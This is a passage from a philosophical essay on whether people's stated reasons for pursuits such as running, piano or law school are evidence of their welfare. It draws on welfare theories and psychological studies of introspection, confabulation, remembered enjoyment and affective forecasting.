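Most of these theories hold that how well a person is doing depends largely on her own attitudes. In a passage that Raibley quotes, the philosopher L. W. Sumner requires any theory of welfare to "make your well-being depend on your own concerns". His own theory, in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), is that a person is well off when she is satisfied with her life and her satisfaction is informed and autonomous.

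The first requirement deals with mistakes. Sumner imagines a woman who has been happy for years with a partner she believes to be devoted, then finds out that he has been using her. He thinks it is up to her how much this changes her view of those years. On his account, information matters if it would change her response to her life. The second requirement concerns where her standards come from. Her satisfaction isn't autonomous if it results from manipulation or indoctrination, or from an upbringing that left her unable to question what she was taught to expect. In practice, Sumner would accept people's reports of their satisfaction unless there is evidence that one of the requirements isn't met.

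The second requirement exists because of adaptive preferences, preferences that people have adjusted to fit what they can get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster compared them to the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. He distinguished this from deliberately learning to live with one's limits, because the fox isn't aware of how his mind was changed.

Amartya Sen argued that poverty and subordination have the same effect, since people who have little hope of change learn to take pleasure in small mercies. One of his examples is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5 per cent of widows, although widows were generally a particularly deprived group. The distortion in reports of contentment could be just as large and much harder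 to notice, because nobody can check them as a doctor can check a report about health.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades. The women there earned less than the men and had no chance of promotion. Jayamma didn't protest, because she took this to be how things were. Suppose she had also said she was content. A theory that counts only informed contentment might still count hers, because she knew what she earned. A hedonist would have to count whatever pleasure she felt, while an objective-list theorist could say she was missing important goods, however she felt about them. The hedonist could reply, in part, that someone content with little may still be in a great deal of pain, and that Jayamma might have been far happier with better pay. Her saying "I'm content" would mainly be evidence of how well off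 she was, not of how well off she could have been.

Discounting such testimony can wrong the people who give it. Serene Khader argues in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that people who put up with bad conditions often understand them well. A woman may defer to her husband because she would lose her home and her standing among her neighbours if she didn't. An outsider who treats her stated reasons as symptoms of oppression implies that she can't judge her own life, and also misses what she knows about her options. Khader keeps the idea of adaptive preferences, but applies it to preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, were formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and would probably change in better ones. To find out whether a preference fits this description, someone has to talk to the person who has it.

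Khader seems right about this, and her point is compatible with Sen's. If deprived people would say "I'm content" whether or not they lacked something important, the statement has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is weak evidence about whether they lack it. Their reasons can still show a good deal about what they care about and what they would lose if their situation changed. A woman who says "I stay because my sons eat before his brother's sons do" is describing a bargain, not reporting contentment, and a helper who knew about it would try to improve the terms before urging her to leave.

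### Does what people want show what welfare is?

A listener needs a theory of welfare to interpret a stated reason, but some philosophers have hoped to derive the theory from the reasons. If happiness is always the last reason people give for their pursuits, perhaps welfare consists only of happiness.

John Stuart Mill's "proof" in *Utilitarianism* (1863) is the best-known argument of this kind. The only proof that an object is visible, he wrote, is that people see it, and in the same way the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. Each person desires her own happiness, so her happiness is a good to her. To show that nothing else is, Mill had to show that people want nothing else for its own sake. He granted that they want virtue, money and music in that way, but he claimed that these things had become parts of their happiness. (He went on to conclude that the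 general happiness is a good to everyone taken together, a step that isn't needed for a question about one person's welfare.)

G. E. Moore objected in 1903 that "visible" means able to be seen, whereas "desirable" means worth desiring, and people can desire things that aren't worth desiring. The objection is fair if Mill meant his argument as a strict proof. On a kinder reading, he was treating desires as fallible evidence, which is roughly how the runner's friend treats what the runner says.

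The claim that people want only happiness is harder to defend. Heathwood wants the human species to continue after his death, and since he doesn't believe in an afterlife, he can't be hoping to enjoy it. Some respondents in the survey by Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues said they would choose an option they expected to make them less happy. Mill could reply that purpose and family are parts of those people's happiness, but if anything a person wants becomes part of her happiness, the claim no longer supports hedonism.

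Heathwood also argues that hedonism would not follow even if everyone wanted only their own pleasure. Inferring hedonism from that claim requires a further premise, that only what a person wants for its own sake is good for her, which is the core of the desire theory. Anyone who accepts this premise has to say that pleasure is good for people because they want it, and that other things would be good for them if they came to want those instead.

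In his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726), more than a century before Mill, Joseph Butler attacked the claim that people want only pleasure. He argued that pleasure in getting a thing presupposes a desire for it. A hungry man enjoys food but would not enjoy swallowing a stone, because he has an appetite only for the food. People who desired nothing but pleasure would have very little to take pleasure in. The runner, for example, may enjoy beating her best time because she wanted to beat it. If so, her report of enjoyment is evidence that she also wanted the faster time, and a desire theorist could say that both the time and the enjoyment are good for her.

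Elliott Sober replied in *Hedonism and Butler's Stone* (1992) that Butler had shown only that a desire for food comes before the pleasure of eating. A person may have wanted the food in the first place because he expected to enjoy it. Some pleasures also need no earlier desire, such as an unexpected scent of lilac. So Butler did not refute the view that people ultimately want only pleasure, but he did show that "because I enjoy it" is weak evidence for that view, since someone with many other ultimate desires would say the same thing when she satisfied one of them.

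### Where the theories agree and where they split

| Theory | "I enjoy it" | "I'll be happy once I'm a lawyer" | "I'd feel guilty if I stopped" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Good in itself | Good if the happiness comes | Good only as far as it spares her pain |
| Desire theory that counts only attraction | Good, because she is getting what attracts her | Good if he gets something that attracts him | Good as far as stopping repels her |
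| Value fulfilment | Good if she values the enjoyment or it helps her live by her values | Good if the happiness does the same for him | Good if the guilt reflects values of her own |
| Objective list | Good, because pleasure is on the list | Good if the happiness comes, and perhaps for the knowledge meanwhile | Depends on what she achieves |
| Enjoying what is good | Good if what she enjoys is worth having | Good if he comes to enjoy something worth having | No benefit unless she also takes pleasure in it |

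The table assumes that each report is true. If a report of enjoyment is true, it is favourable evidence on almost any theory, provided that the activity is decent and the person is glad to enjoy it. Even Raibley, who denies that happiness is the same as well-being, thinks that nobody reaches an especially high level of well-being without happiness. The theories differ when someone despises her own enjoyment, enjoys something worthless, or would stop enjoying the activity if she knew the truth, but few runners are in any of those positions.

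A report of expected happiness is different because no theory in the table counts the expectation itself as a benefit. All of them allow that the student may benefit if the happiness comes, though some attach conditions. So whichever theory is true, the strength of his report as evidence of his welfare depends mainly on how reliable his forecast is.

The theories disagree more sharply about "It matters to me." A value-fulfilment theorist will treat it as excellent evidence that a pursuit is good for someone if she is succeeding at it. A desire theorist who follows Heathwood will also look for some enthusiasm. A hedonist will conclude only that success will probably please the person who gives this reason.

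The theories disagree most about the pianist's answer, but her friend can help her without settling which theory is right. He could ask whether she ever enjoys playing and whether she would be glad to be good at it. If she sincerely says yes to both, she has some reason of her own to carry on, according to every theory in the table. If she says no to both, the best remaining case for the piano is that achievement benefits a person who neither enjoys it nor cares about it, and Heathwood's example of Henry makes that hard to believe.

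## Do people know why they do what they do?

When the runner says "because I enjoy it", her friend will probably assume that enjoyment is what motivates her to run. That is the accuracy condition, and the runner seems better placed than anyone else to say whether it holds. But in some experiments people confabulate, meaning they sincerely give a reason that played no part in what they did. Her friend can't rule out that the runner is doing the same, so it matters how often people confabulate and about what.

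### Stockings, detergent and a job applicant

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the best-known case against trusting people's explanations of their own behaviour. In one experiment, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings, said which was the best quality and explained why. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position might have affected their choice, virtually everyone said no.

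In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words and later did a word-association task. Students who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the share of students who gave the target word rose from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never cited a pair as the reason for an answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

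Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions by judging what would plausibly make someone act as they did, often using ideas shared by everyone around them, rather than by looking inward. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may simply have asked himself why people enjoy parties. The only private information he used might be that nobody he strongly disliked was there. The runner could have reached her answer the same way, from common knowledge about why people run.

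To test this idea, Nisbett and Bellows compared people's explanations with outsiders' guesses. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. Some versions of the file mentioned that she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had been in a serious car accident or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Some readers also expected to meet her. The readers rated how intelligent, likable, sympathetic and flexible she seemed, then said how each of these factors had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the file guessed how such factors would affect the ratings.

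The experimenters worked out the real effects by comparing the average ratings given by women who had read different versions. For intelligence, the readers' reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The observers' guesses did slightly better, at 0.98. For likability, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' reports were close to worthless, with correlations of −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did about as badly. The readers and the observers agreed closely about every rating.

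A correct explanation doesn't show self-knowledge if a stranger could have guessed it. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a report should count as a sign of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer given a general description of the situation. The comparison also matters to the runner's friend, who is an observer himself. If the runner takes her answer entirely from common beliefs about running, he learns nothing about her motives by asking.

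Nisbett and Wilson's view was less sweeping than the title of their article suggests. They thought people are often right about why they respond as they do when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. For example, a person who has just been hit by a stranger knows why he dislikes the stranger. They also accepted that people know more than observers do about their own feelings, evaluations and plans, and about whether they are acting on a particular intention. So even on their view, the runner can know that she enjoys running, though she may not know whether she runs because she enjoys it.

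### What the critics disputed

Nisbett and Wilson said they chose their situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, so their experiments show that confabulation happens but not how common it is. They also said they were no better at predicting which factors would matter than their participants were at reporting which had. They conceded that the people who chose stockings might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

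What those people got wrong is also debatable. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article about the stocking experiment, argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with the psychological causes of that process. If a woman chose the last pair because it felt softest, softness was her motivating reason, even if she was unaware that the pair's position made it seem so. This defence works if softness occurred to her before she chose. If it first occurred to her when the interviewer asked, she was confabulating. The experiment can't show which happened.

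Smith and Miller, in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), objected that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their position in a way that no evidence could refute. The objection is understandable, because Nisbett and Wilson explain wrong reports by bad theories and right reports by good ones. Their best answer is the comparison with observers, since people who reliably did better than observers would be evidence against their position. Smith and Miller also argued that several of the experiments used the wrong statistical tests. They reanalysed the data about the job applicant and found what they considered clear evidence that the readers did have access to their own mental processes. They recommended asking under what conditions people have such access, which also seems a more useful question for the runner's friend.

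*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) raises another problem with the comparison, arguing that the test is confounded if similar answers from participants and observers count as evidence against access. Two people can reach the same answer by different routes. A participant who read the job file might remember being impressed by the applicant's grades, while an observer infers that good grades generally impress people. Their answers would match even though only the observer was guessing. If observers do as well as participants, that is therefore weak evidence against self-knowledge, though it would be good evidence for self-knowledge if they did worse.

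Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can reliably report what they were paying attention to, provided they still remember it. If a question asks for anything else, they have to infer an answer. Ericsson and Simon thought many of the questions in the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed were of this kind. Some gave so much background that participants could work out an answer without remembering anything. Others asked people to compare themselves with participants in a different version of the experiment, or to imagine a situation they hadn't been in. A woman who read about the spilled coffee has no memory of how she would have rated the applicant without it. Many questions also came too late for people to easily remember what they had been thinking.

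People did much better when experimenters asked about specific decisions at the time. In one study that Ericsson and Simon cite, participants sorted cards and gave a reason for each placement, and the reason was consistent with the placement on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. Card sorting is an unusually favourable case, though, because the sorting rule is what the person is thinking about. Ericsson and Simon themselves say that for many activities people's motives may not be directly available to report, or available at all.

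Ericsson and Simon's account suggests that "why do you run?" is a poor question. To answer it, the runner has to summarize hundreds of mornings, most of which she has forgotten. She might remember the answer to "What went through your mind when the alarm rang today?" Details are also harder to make up than summaries. Ericsson and Simon note that a person who merely agrees that she solved a problem in stages may be guessing, but it is hard to explain how she could describe the right stages without having gone through them. If the runner says she lay in bed looking forward to the path by the river, that is better evidence than "I enjoy it".

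### Explaining a choice one didn't make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues used a conjuring trick to produce confabulation. They showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On a few trials, they secretly handed over the other photograph instead. Participants detected only about a quarter of the swaps, even counting people who said afterwards that they had noticed something. When they missed a swap, they usually explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. The researchers called this choice blindness.

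In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) remarked that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but that no experimental research programme was continuing its work. Choice blindness experiments avoid one problem with the stocking experiment, which is that people who chose the right-hand stockings may really have thought them softer. Someone who praises a face she didn't choose can't be reporting why she chose the other one.

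The experiment shows that people can give a fluent and sincere explanation without remembering any reason for their choice. But it doesn't follow that their explanations are false when nobody has swapped the photographs. A person may report her real reasons when she remembers them and make some up when she doesn't. People also have little cause to remember why they slightly preferred one stranger's face to another's. The runner, however, would notice if someone replaced her running with swimming, and she would be unlikely to start explaining why she likes to swim.

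Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013, but for some choices an interviewer helped the participant recall and describe the experience of choosing before she saw the manipulated result. Participants detected about four in five swaps with this help but missed most swaps without it. This suggests that people often have more information about their choices than they use when someone simply asks them why. It is less clear that the guidance improved their knowledge of their reasons, because someone who has spent several minutes describing a face will recognize it more easily even if she is still mistaken about what attracted her to it.

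### Choosing homes and films

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest recent evidence that people do know their reasons. The researchers ran five studies with 1,144 American adults. In three of the studies, participants made 100 choices, each between two homes to rent or two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for the homes, or plot and dialogue for the films. The homes were hypothetical, but people who chose films had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't mention that they would have to report it afterwards.

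From each person's choices, the researchers estimated how much weight she had given each attribute. In the standard model of such choices, a person multiplies each attribute's value by the weight she gives it and adds up the results:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉.

Here x₁ might be a home's size and w₁ how much size matters to her. She picks the home with the higher total, V. If she almost always picks the larger home, however bad its kitchen, a large weight for size will fit her choices best. The researchers compared these fitted weights with the weights she reported.

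The average correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, so they could get a high correlation just by naming it. Excluding everyone who relied on one attribute lowered the averages only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

People were worse at reporting how they had combined the attributes. Morris and colleagues described three common shortcuts. A person can decide on one attribute alone, treat every attribute she cares about as equally important, or notice which option is better on each attribute but ignore by how much. Between 35 and 47 per cent of participants correctly reported which of these shortcuts they had and hadn't used, compared with one in six by chance. This weakness isn't very worrying for a friend who wants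 to know the runner's reasons, because he wants to know what matters to her and doesn't need to know how she combines those things to reach a decision.

In the other two studies, each observer saw all of one participant's choices and then tried to report that participant's weights and method. The choosers did better, even though only the observers earned more for being accurate. The observers' average correlations were lower than the choosers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts them at about 0.63 and 0.32. The choosers' reports also explained about twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights for homes, and five times as much for films.

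This was a harder test than Nisbett and Wilson's, because their observers had only a brief description of the situation, whereas these observers saw every choice. The choosers must have had some further source of information, which could have been introspection or knowledge of their own tastes. Someone who has always hated small flats could infer that she gave size a lot of weight. Morris and colleagues think knowledge of tastes is unlikely to be the full explanation, because people with more experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate. Observers who resembled their chooser in age, background and so on didn't do better either. They accept that these findings don't settle the matter. The answer matters little to the runner's friend, because either way the runner would know something about her reasons that he couldn't learn by watching her.

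The results would have surprised many specialists. Morris and colleagues described the homes studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation for the weights. Their average prediction was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted higher. The experts were much better at predicting how many people would report their method correctly.

Accuracy varied widely between people. Some were almost perfectly accurate, while others did worse than chance. Participants also completed questionnaires about how well they knew themselves, but their answers didn't predict their accuracy. So the runner's friend shouldn't give her answer extra weight just because she believes she knows herself well.

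These findings are compatible with most of what Nisbett and Wilson observed. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right about influences that are noticeable and plausible, as the attributes in a table are. Morris and colleagues didn't ask whether a home's place on the screen had affected anyone's choice. A person may know quite precisely how much she cares about kitchens and have no idea that she favours whatever is on the right. But the new results contradict the claim that people know no more about their reasons than a well-informed observer does.

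### Less favourable results

The choices in these studies may have been unusually easy to report. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, criticize older experiments for requiring more than 100 choices. They think this probably tired people and pushed them towards simple strategies they might not normally use, such as deciding on one attribute. That could explain why half the people in the homes studies relied on a single attribute. Morris and colleagues raise a similar concern, but point out that people with more complicated strategies were still fairly accurate.

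Cash and Oppenheimer's own method uses far fewer choices. In their first study, people chose 14 times among three homes, and a statistical model estimated their weights. In a later study, people who reported their weights more accurately were also more satisfied with their choices, which Cash and Oppenheimer call suggestive evidence. This fits their example of a driver who tells a car salesman that she wants to go off-road, although fuel economy matters most to her. She ends up with a Jeep and resents her weekly fuel bill.

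People did much worse in a study of food choices. In Farber's *What You Bring to the Table* (2026), 471 students and paid adults made 27 choices between foods that differed on nine nutritional and sensory attributes. They also ranked the attributes. Only 12.9 per cent ranked first the attribute that seemed to have mattered most in their choices, when guessing would have produced about 11 per cent. Given this result, the runner's friend might wonder whether the runner knows why she runs.

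But this is a bachelor's thesis and deserves much less weight than the studies by Morris and colleagues. Their simulations showed that measuring each person's weights accurately required many choices, so 27 may have been too few. Farber also couldn't identify a systematic strategy for 53.8 per cent of participants. If someone's choices follow no clear pattern, the top-ranked attribute may be there by chance, and their failure to name it is weak evidence that they lack self-knowledge.

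People may instead have ranked the attributes by how much they thought each one ought to matter, and then chosen what tasted good. Cash and Oppenheimer avoided this problem by asking people to think back to the choices they had just made rather than say how important each attribute seemed to them now. Someone who asks a friend "why do you eat that?" rarely draws this distinction, so the answer may describe the friend's ideals. The same could happen with running, which most people admire.

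### From laboratory choices to long pursuits

The runner chooses between running and staying in bed without a table comparing them on nine attributes. Morris and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work, because influences may be harder to notice when nobody has written them down. She also makes this choice repeatedly over years, which could make her reasons easier or harder to know.

A runner has many chances to notice what motivates her. If she still gets up at six while her training partner is away for a month, she learns something about her motives that a person choosing stockings once can't. She also knows her own plans and intentions, which even Nisbett and Wilson counted as private knowledge. They describe older studies of people with a great deal of practice, in which clinical psychologists and stockbrokers judged patients or shares and then said how heavily they had relied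 on each piece of information. Almost all of the studies found at least some match between what these professionals said and what they did. Nisbett and Wilson replied that such people learn explicit rules for their judgements and may only be repeating them. This objection applies less to the runner because nobody teaches her a rule for why she should run, although she may pick up reasons from magazines.

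But people can also go years without discovering that they are wrong. Nisbett and Wilson give the example of an insomniac who blames his sleeplessness on stress. He can always find some stress in his life, and if he sleeps well during the worst week of the year, he can say he was exhausted. The runner could likewise explain away every morning she didn't enjoy by saying that she was tired or the weather was bad.

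Explanations may also become less reliable with time. Nisbett and Wilson expected them to become more stereotyped as the events recede, because people forget the details and fill the gaps with what usually happens. People may also fail to notice that their attitudes have changed. In an experiment by Bem and McConnell that Nisbett and Wilson describe, students wrote essays against their own opinions and then shifted towards the view they had argued for. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion as their old one. If a pursuit can change people in the same way, the law student may have started for one reason and kept going for another, yet sincerely believe that his reason never changed.

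A long pursuit may also depend on causes that seem too small to mention. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people expect big effects to have big causes and overlook the influence of things that didn't happen. The student may be in law school partly because a friend was filling in the same application form, and he may have stayed because nobody suggested anything else. Neither sounds like a reason to spend several years in law school, so if someone asks why he is there, he will probably talk about happiness.

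Other people's influence is especially easy to miss. The psychologists Latané and Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present. Their participants persistently denied being affected this way, though the researchers asked about it in every way they could think of. The student could be just as unaware of how his father's expectations affect him. He may also prefer not to know. *Self-Knowledge*, a review of psychological research, says that the most commonly cited explanation for people's ignorance of themselves is that they are motivated to keep some things out of mind. If he does know, he may not want to say so. Choices among kitchens and film plots involve almost none of these obstacles to knowing or stating one's reasons, so the high correlations that Morris and colleagues found probably overstate how well people know why they pursue status,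 please their parents or stay in a marriage.

How much these problems matter depends on the reason a person gives. If the runner enjoys running, she can notice this while she runs, and it is a plausible cause of her running. Even on Nisbett and Wilson's theory, she could well be right. But "I enjoy it" is also the first answer anyone would think of. The pianist's "I'd feel guilty if I stopped" is less flattering and less expected, so she is less likely to have picked it up from common beliefs about why people play the piano. It also refers to a feeling she has presumably had on evenings when she skipped practice. The student's answer seems the least secure. Both the answer and the career are respectable, and the happiness he mentions is years away, so he has no experience of it to show him whether it is what keeps him studying.

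When people explain why they have kept up a long pursuit, their most common mistake is probably leaving out some of their reasons. A runner may be moved by enjoyment, her training partner, her doctor's advice and the memory of being picked last for teams at school, but mention only the enjoyment. The omission matters most when a friend tries to predict what she would do if she stopped enjoying it. She might give up running within a week, or she might carry on for years because her training partner is waiting for her.

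## Are people right about what they enjoy and what will make them happy?

Even if the runner is right that she gets up to run because she enjoys it, she may enjoy it less than she thinks. A pursuit meets the delivery condition if it brings what the stated reason names. The law student is in a worse position to judge this than the runner, because he has to predict how he will feel as a lawyer without ever having been one, while she only has to know what hundreds of past runs were like.

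### Comparing memories with the moment

To check a report of enjoyment, a psychologist needs a record of what the person felt at the time. One method is experience sampling, in which a phone or pager prompts the person at random moments during the day to record what she is doing and how she feels. She has little chance to forget or embellish her feelings, but the prompts interrupt her and could easily miss a half-hour run. In 2004, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues introduced a cheaper alternative, the day reconstruction method, in which people divide the previous day into episodes and rate how they felt during each one. Going through the day in order should bring back particular moments, so that people rely less on general beliefs about what they like.

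When 909 working women in Texas used this method, they gave high ratings to socializing and relaxing and low ones to working and commuting. Looking after their children came well down the list, only a little above housework. But in surveys that ask in general terms what people enjoy, parents put time with their children near the top. Someone who says "I enjoy it" is also answering in general terms. Both kinds of answer may be honest. A mother who thinks about her children in general probably thinks about how much she loves them, whereas one who reconstructs yesterday remembers specific tasks, such as getting their shoes on.

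Memories of a single episode can mislead as well. Kahneman and others found that how people remember an experience depends mostly on its most intense moment and its end, and hardly at all on how long it lasted. In one experiment, people held a hand in painfully cold water for a minute in one trial, and in another kept it there for thirty seconds more while the water warmed slightly. The longer trial involved more pain, but most people remembered it as milder and chose to repeat it. Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein have argued that people neglect duration partly because they take "how was it?" as a request for an average. That seems a reasonable reading of the question, but it wouldn't justify choosing to repeat the trial with more pain.

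People often remember activities as more enjoyable than they found them at the time. *What to Do on Spring Break?* (Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues, 2003) describes a study of cyclists on a three-week tour of California. During the tour, the cyclists complained of rain, exhaustion and dull companions, but afterwards they remembered it much more fondly. Researchers have found similar gaps among visitors to Disneyland and people who ran the Chicago Marathon.

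### Which enjoyment makes people go back?

Wirtz and colleagues studied whether people decide to repeat an experience because of how it felt or because of how they remember it. They followed 41 students through spring break. Before leaving, the students predicted how intensely they would feel five pleasant and five unpleasant emotions, and how much they would enjoy the break overall. During the break, a handheld computer prompted them at seven random times a day to answer the same questions about the present moment. The students answered again a few days after returning and about four weeks after the break. Roughly a week later, the researchers asked whether they would take the same trip again, knowing what they now knew.

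The students predicted and remembered both more enjoyment and more unpleasant emotion than they had reported on average during the trip. Wirtz and colleagues suggest that people leave out the neutral stretches between notable events, such as waiting for buses. If they are right, the students' memories exaggerated both kinds of emotion, and the usual phrase "rosy view" describes only the exaggerated enjoyment.

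Students who gave their trips higher ratings during the trip were keener to go again. But when the researchers put the predicted, momentary and remembered ratings into one statistical model, only the remembered ratings predicted this wish. Roughly, two students who remembered their trips equally fondly were about equally keen to repeat them, even if one had enjoyed hers less at the time. Unreliable momentary ratings can't explain this, because each student's score averaged dozens of answers.

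The study was small, and it measured the students' wish to travel rather than actual bookings. Memory also had an advantage as a predictor, because the students answered the last memory questionnaire only about a week before they said whether they would go again, and both times they were looking back at the trip as a whole. Even so, the result suggests how the runner could be right about her motive and still overstate what running gives her. If she runs because she remembers enjoying it, "because I enjoy it" accurately describes her motive, but she may remember more enjoyment than she felt.

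People who remember enjoying something probably did enjoy it. In the study, students' ratings during the trip were closely related to their later memories, so those who remembered a good trip had generally had one. A friend who hears "I enjoy it" can reasonably conclude that the runner gets some enjoyment from running, but not how much.

Years of running may not correct a runner's mistaken belief that she enjoys it. Schwarz and Xu (2011), in *Why don't we learn from poor choices?*, argue that experience often fails to teach people what they enjoy because their expectations, choices and memories all agree with one another. Wirtz and colleagues found some support for this, since the students' expectations influenced their memories beyond the effect of what they had reported during the trip. A runner who expects to enjoy running may remember that she did, and so go out again, however she felt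 during the run. According to *The hedonic expectancy gap* (2026), people may also remember their earlier forecasts as more accurate than they were, which would hide the mistake even from someone looking for it.

But anticipation and fond memories are pleasures too, so a hedonist has to count them. An article from the Association for Psychological Science reports one team's conclusion that people may go on holiday partly because they know they will enjoy looking forward to it and looking back on it for longer than the holiday lasts. If one of the Californian cyclists has happily told the story of the rain for twenty years, the tour may have been good for him after all, although "I enjoyed it" would be a misleading explanation.

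### Can people be wrong about what they feel now?

Experience sampling assumes that people can at least say how they feel when the pager goes off. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts this in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008). When his wife tells him he seems angry about having to do the dishes, he sincerely looks for the anger, doesn't find it and denies being angry. But he thinks he is usually wrong, because she reads his face better than he reads his own mind. He also thinks people know surprisingly little about what their emotions are like, such as whether they feel joy in the body. In his view, people are confident about such things mainly because nobody can show them they are mistaken.

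Daniel Haybron raises a related worry about moods in *Do We Know How Happy We Are?* (2007). People get used to a refrigerator's hum and notice it only when it stops, and they may likewise stop noticing that they are tense or faintly anxious. A mood can affect everything a person does without her ever noticing it. If the runner has been under strain for a year, she might still report feeling fine each time the pager goes off.

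The psychologist Russell Hurlburt, who debated Schwitzgebel in *Describing Inner Experience?* (2007), replies that people can learn to describe their experience well if an interviewer trains them and asks only about the moment just before the signal. His claim resembles what Ericsson and Simon found about reports of thinking. It seems plausible, but it is hard to see what could prove that the trained descriptions are the true ones.

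The runner doesn't need to describe her experience in much detail, either. If Heathwood is right that enjoying something means having a favourable attitude to it while it lasts, she mainly needs to know whether she was glad to be running or wished it would end. Haybron's refrigerator is also a better comparison for moods than for the pleasure of a run, because she is often attending to that pleasure. And if she overlooks the same background tension at her desk and while running, her ratings may be too high for both, but the difference between them may be about right. She could then still tell that she likes running better than working.

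Schwitzgebel's example suggests one case in which she could be wrong even about this. He had a reason not to find his anger, because it would have been embarrassing. Someone who has told all her friends that she loves running, and has bought a running watch, has a similar reason not to notice that she is bored.

### Wanting something without liking it

In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to stimulate certain parts of their own brains. Many scientists called these areas pleasure centres, assuming that an animal that keeps doing something must enjoy it.

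The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has spent much of his career showing that wanting something and liking it can occur separately. Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do, so their faces give some indication of what they like. Rats that have lost nearly all the dopamine in their brains ignore food and will starve unless someone feeds them, but they still lick their lips when someone puts sugar water in their mouths. They seem to like the food without wanting it. Conversely, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein found that electrical stimulation could make rats eat eagerly without showing any more signs of liking what they ate.

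Berridge therefore distinguishes liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, a pull towards it that doesn't depend on judging it worth having. The two normally go together. In 1993 he and Terry Robinson proposed that addictive drugs make the brain's wanting system more sensitive, so that craving for a drug can grow while the pleasure it gives stays the same or shrinks. Rats' facial expressions are only indirect evidence of pleasure. Most pursuits are also not much like drugs, but many people will recognize the pattern from playing slot machines or using their phones.

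A man might play a game on his phone until two every morning, feeling a strong pull towards it and knowing that he keeps going back. If someone asks him why, he will probably say that he enjoys it, because that is the usual explanation of why people repeatedly do things that nobody makes them do. Nisbett and Wilson would expect him to say this whether or not it was true. If the game now gives him little pleasure, his answer fails both the accuracy condition and the delivery condition, even though it is sincere and he could repeat it for years.

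A friend could check whether this has happened by asking him how the game feels twenty minutes in. People often want something most before they start, so eagerness to start is poor evidence that they like what follows. If the runner hates the alarm and grumbles her way to the front door but is glad to be out by the time she reaches the river, she seems to like running more than she wants to run. Her report of enjoyment then deserves more trust than the same report from someone who can't skip a day even with an injured foot.

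### Professors, voters and the newly single

The law student's stated reason depends on a prediction about future feelings, which psychologists call affective forecasting. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting*, people predict very accurately whether an event will make them feel good or bad. But they often misjudge how strongly they will feel and for how long.

The best-known early evidence comes from Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*. In one of their studies, 33 assistant professors at the University of Texas predicted how happy they would be in general, on a scale from 1 to 7, at various times after getting or being denied tenure, a permanent academic post. Another 67 people who had already been through the decision reported how happy they were. For the first five years, the assistant professors predicted an average of 5.90 if they got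 tenure and 3.42 if they didn't, a gap of almost two and a half points. Among people whose decision had come within the last five years, those who got tenure reported an average of 5.24 and those who didn't reported 4.71, a gap of about half a point. The assistant professors' predictions for the following five years were about right.

These figures are less reliable than their fame suggests. Only seven respondents had failed to get tenure in the previous five years. The predictions and the reported outcomes also came from different people. As Gilbert and colleagues point out, the assistant professors who most dreaded failure may have worked hardest to avoid it, so those who failed may have been the ones who minded least.

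To avoid this problem, they asked voters leaving a Texas polling station in 1994 to predict how they would feel a month after the election for governor, then telephoned them when the month had passed. Supporters of the losing candidate had predicted that their happiness would fall from 5.00 to 4.07 on the same kind of scale, but it was 5.33. The researchers reached only 25 of the 57 voters, but this time the forecasts and the later ratings came from the same people.

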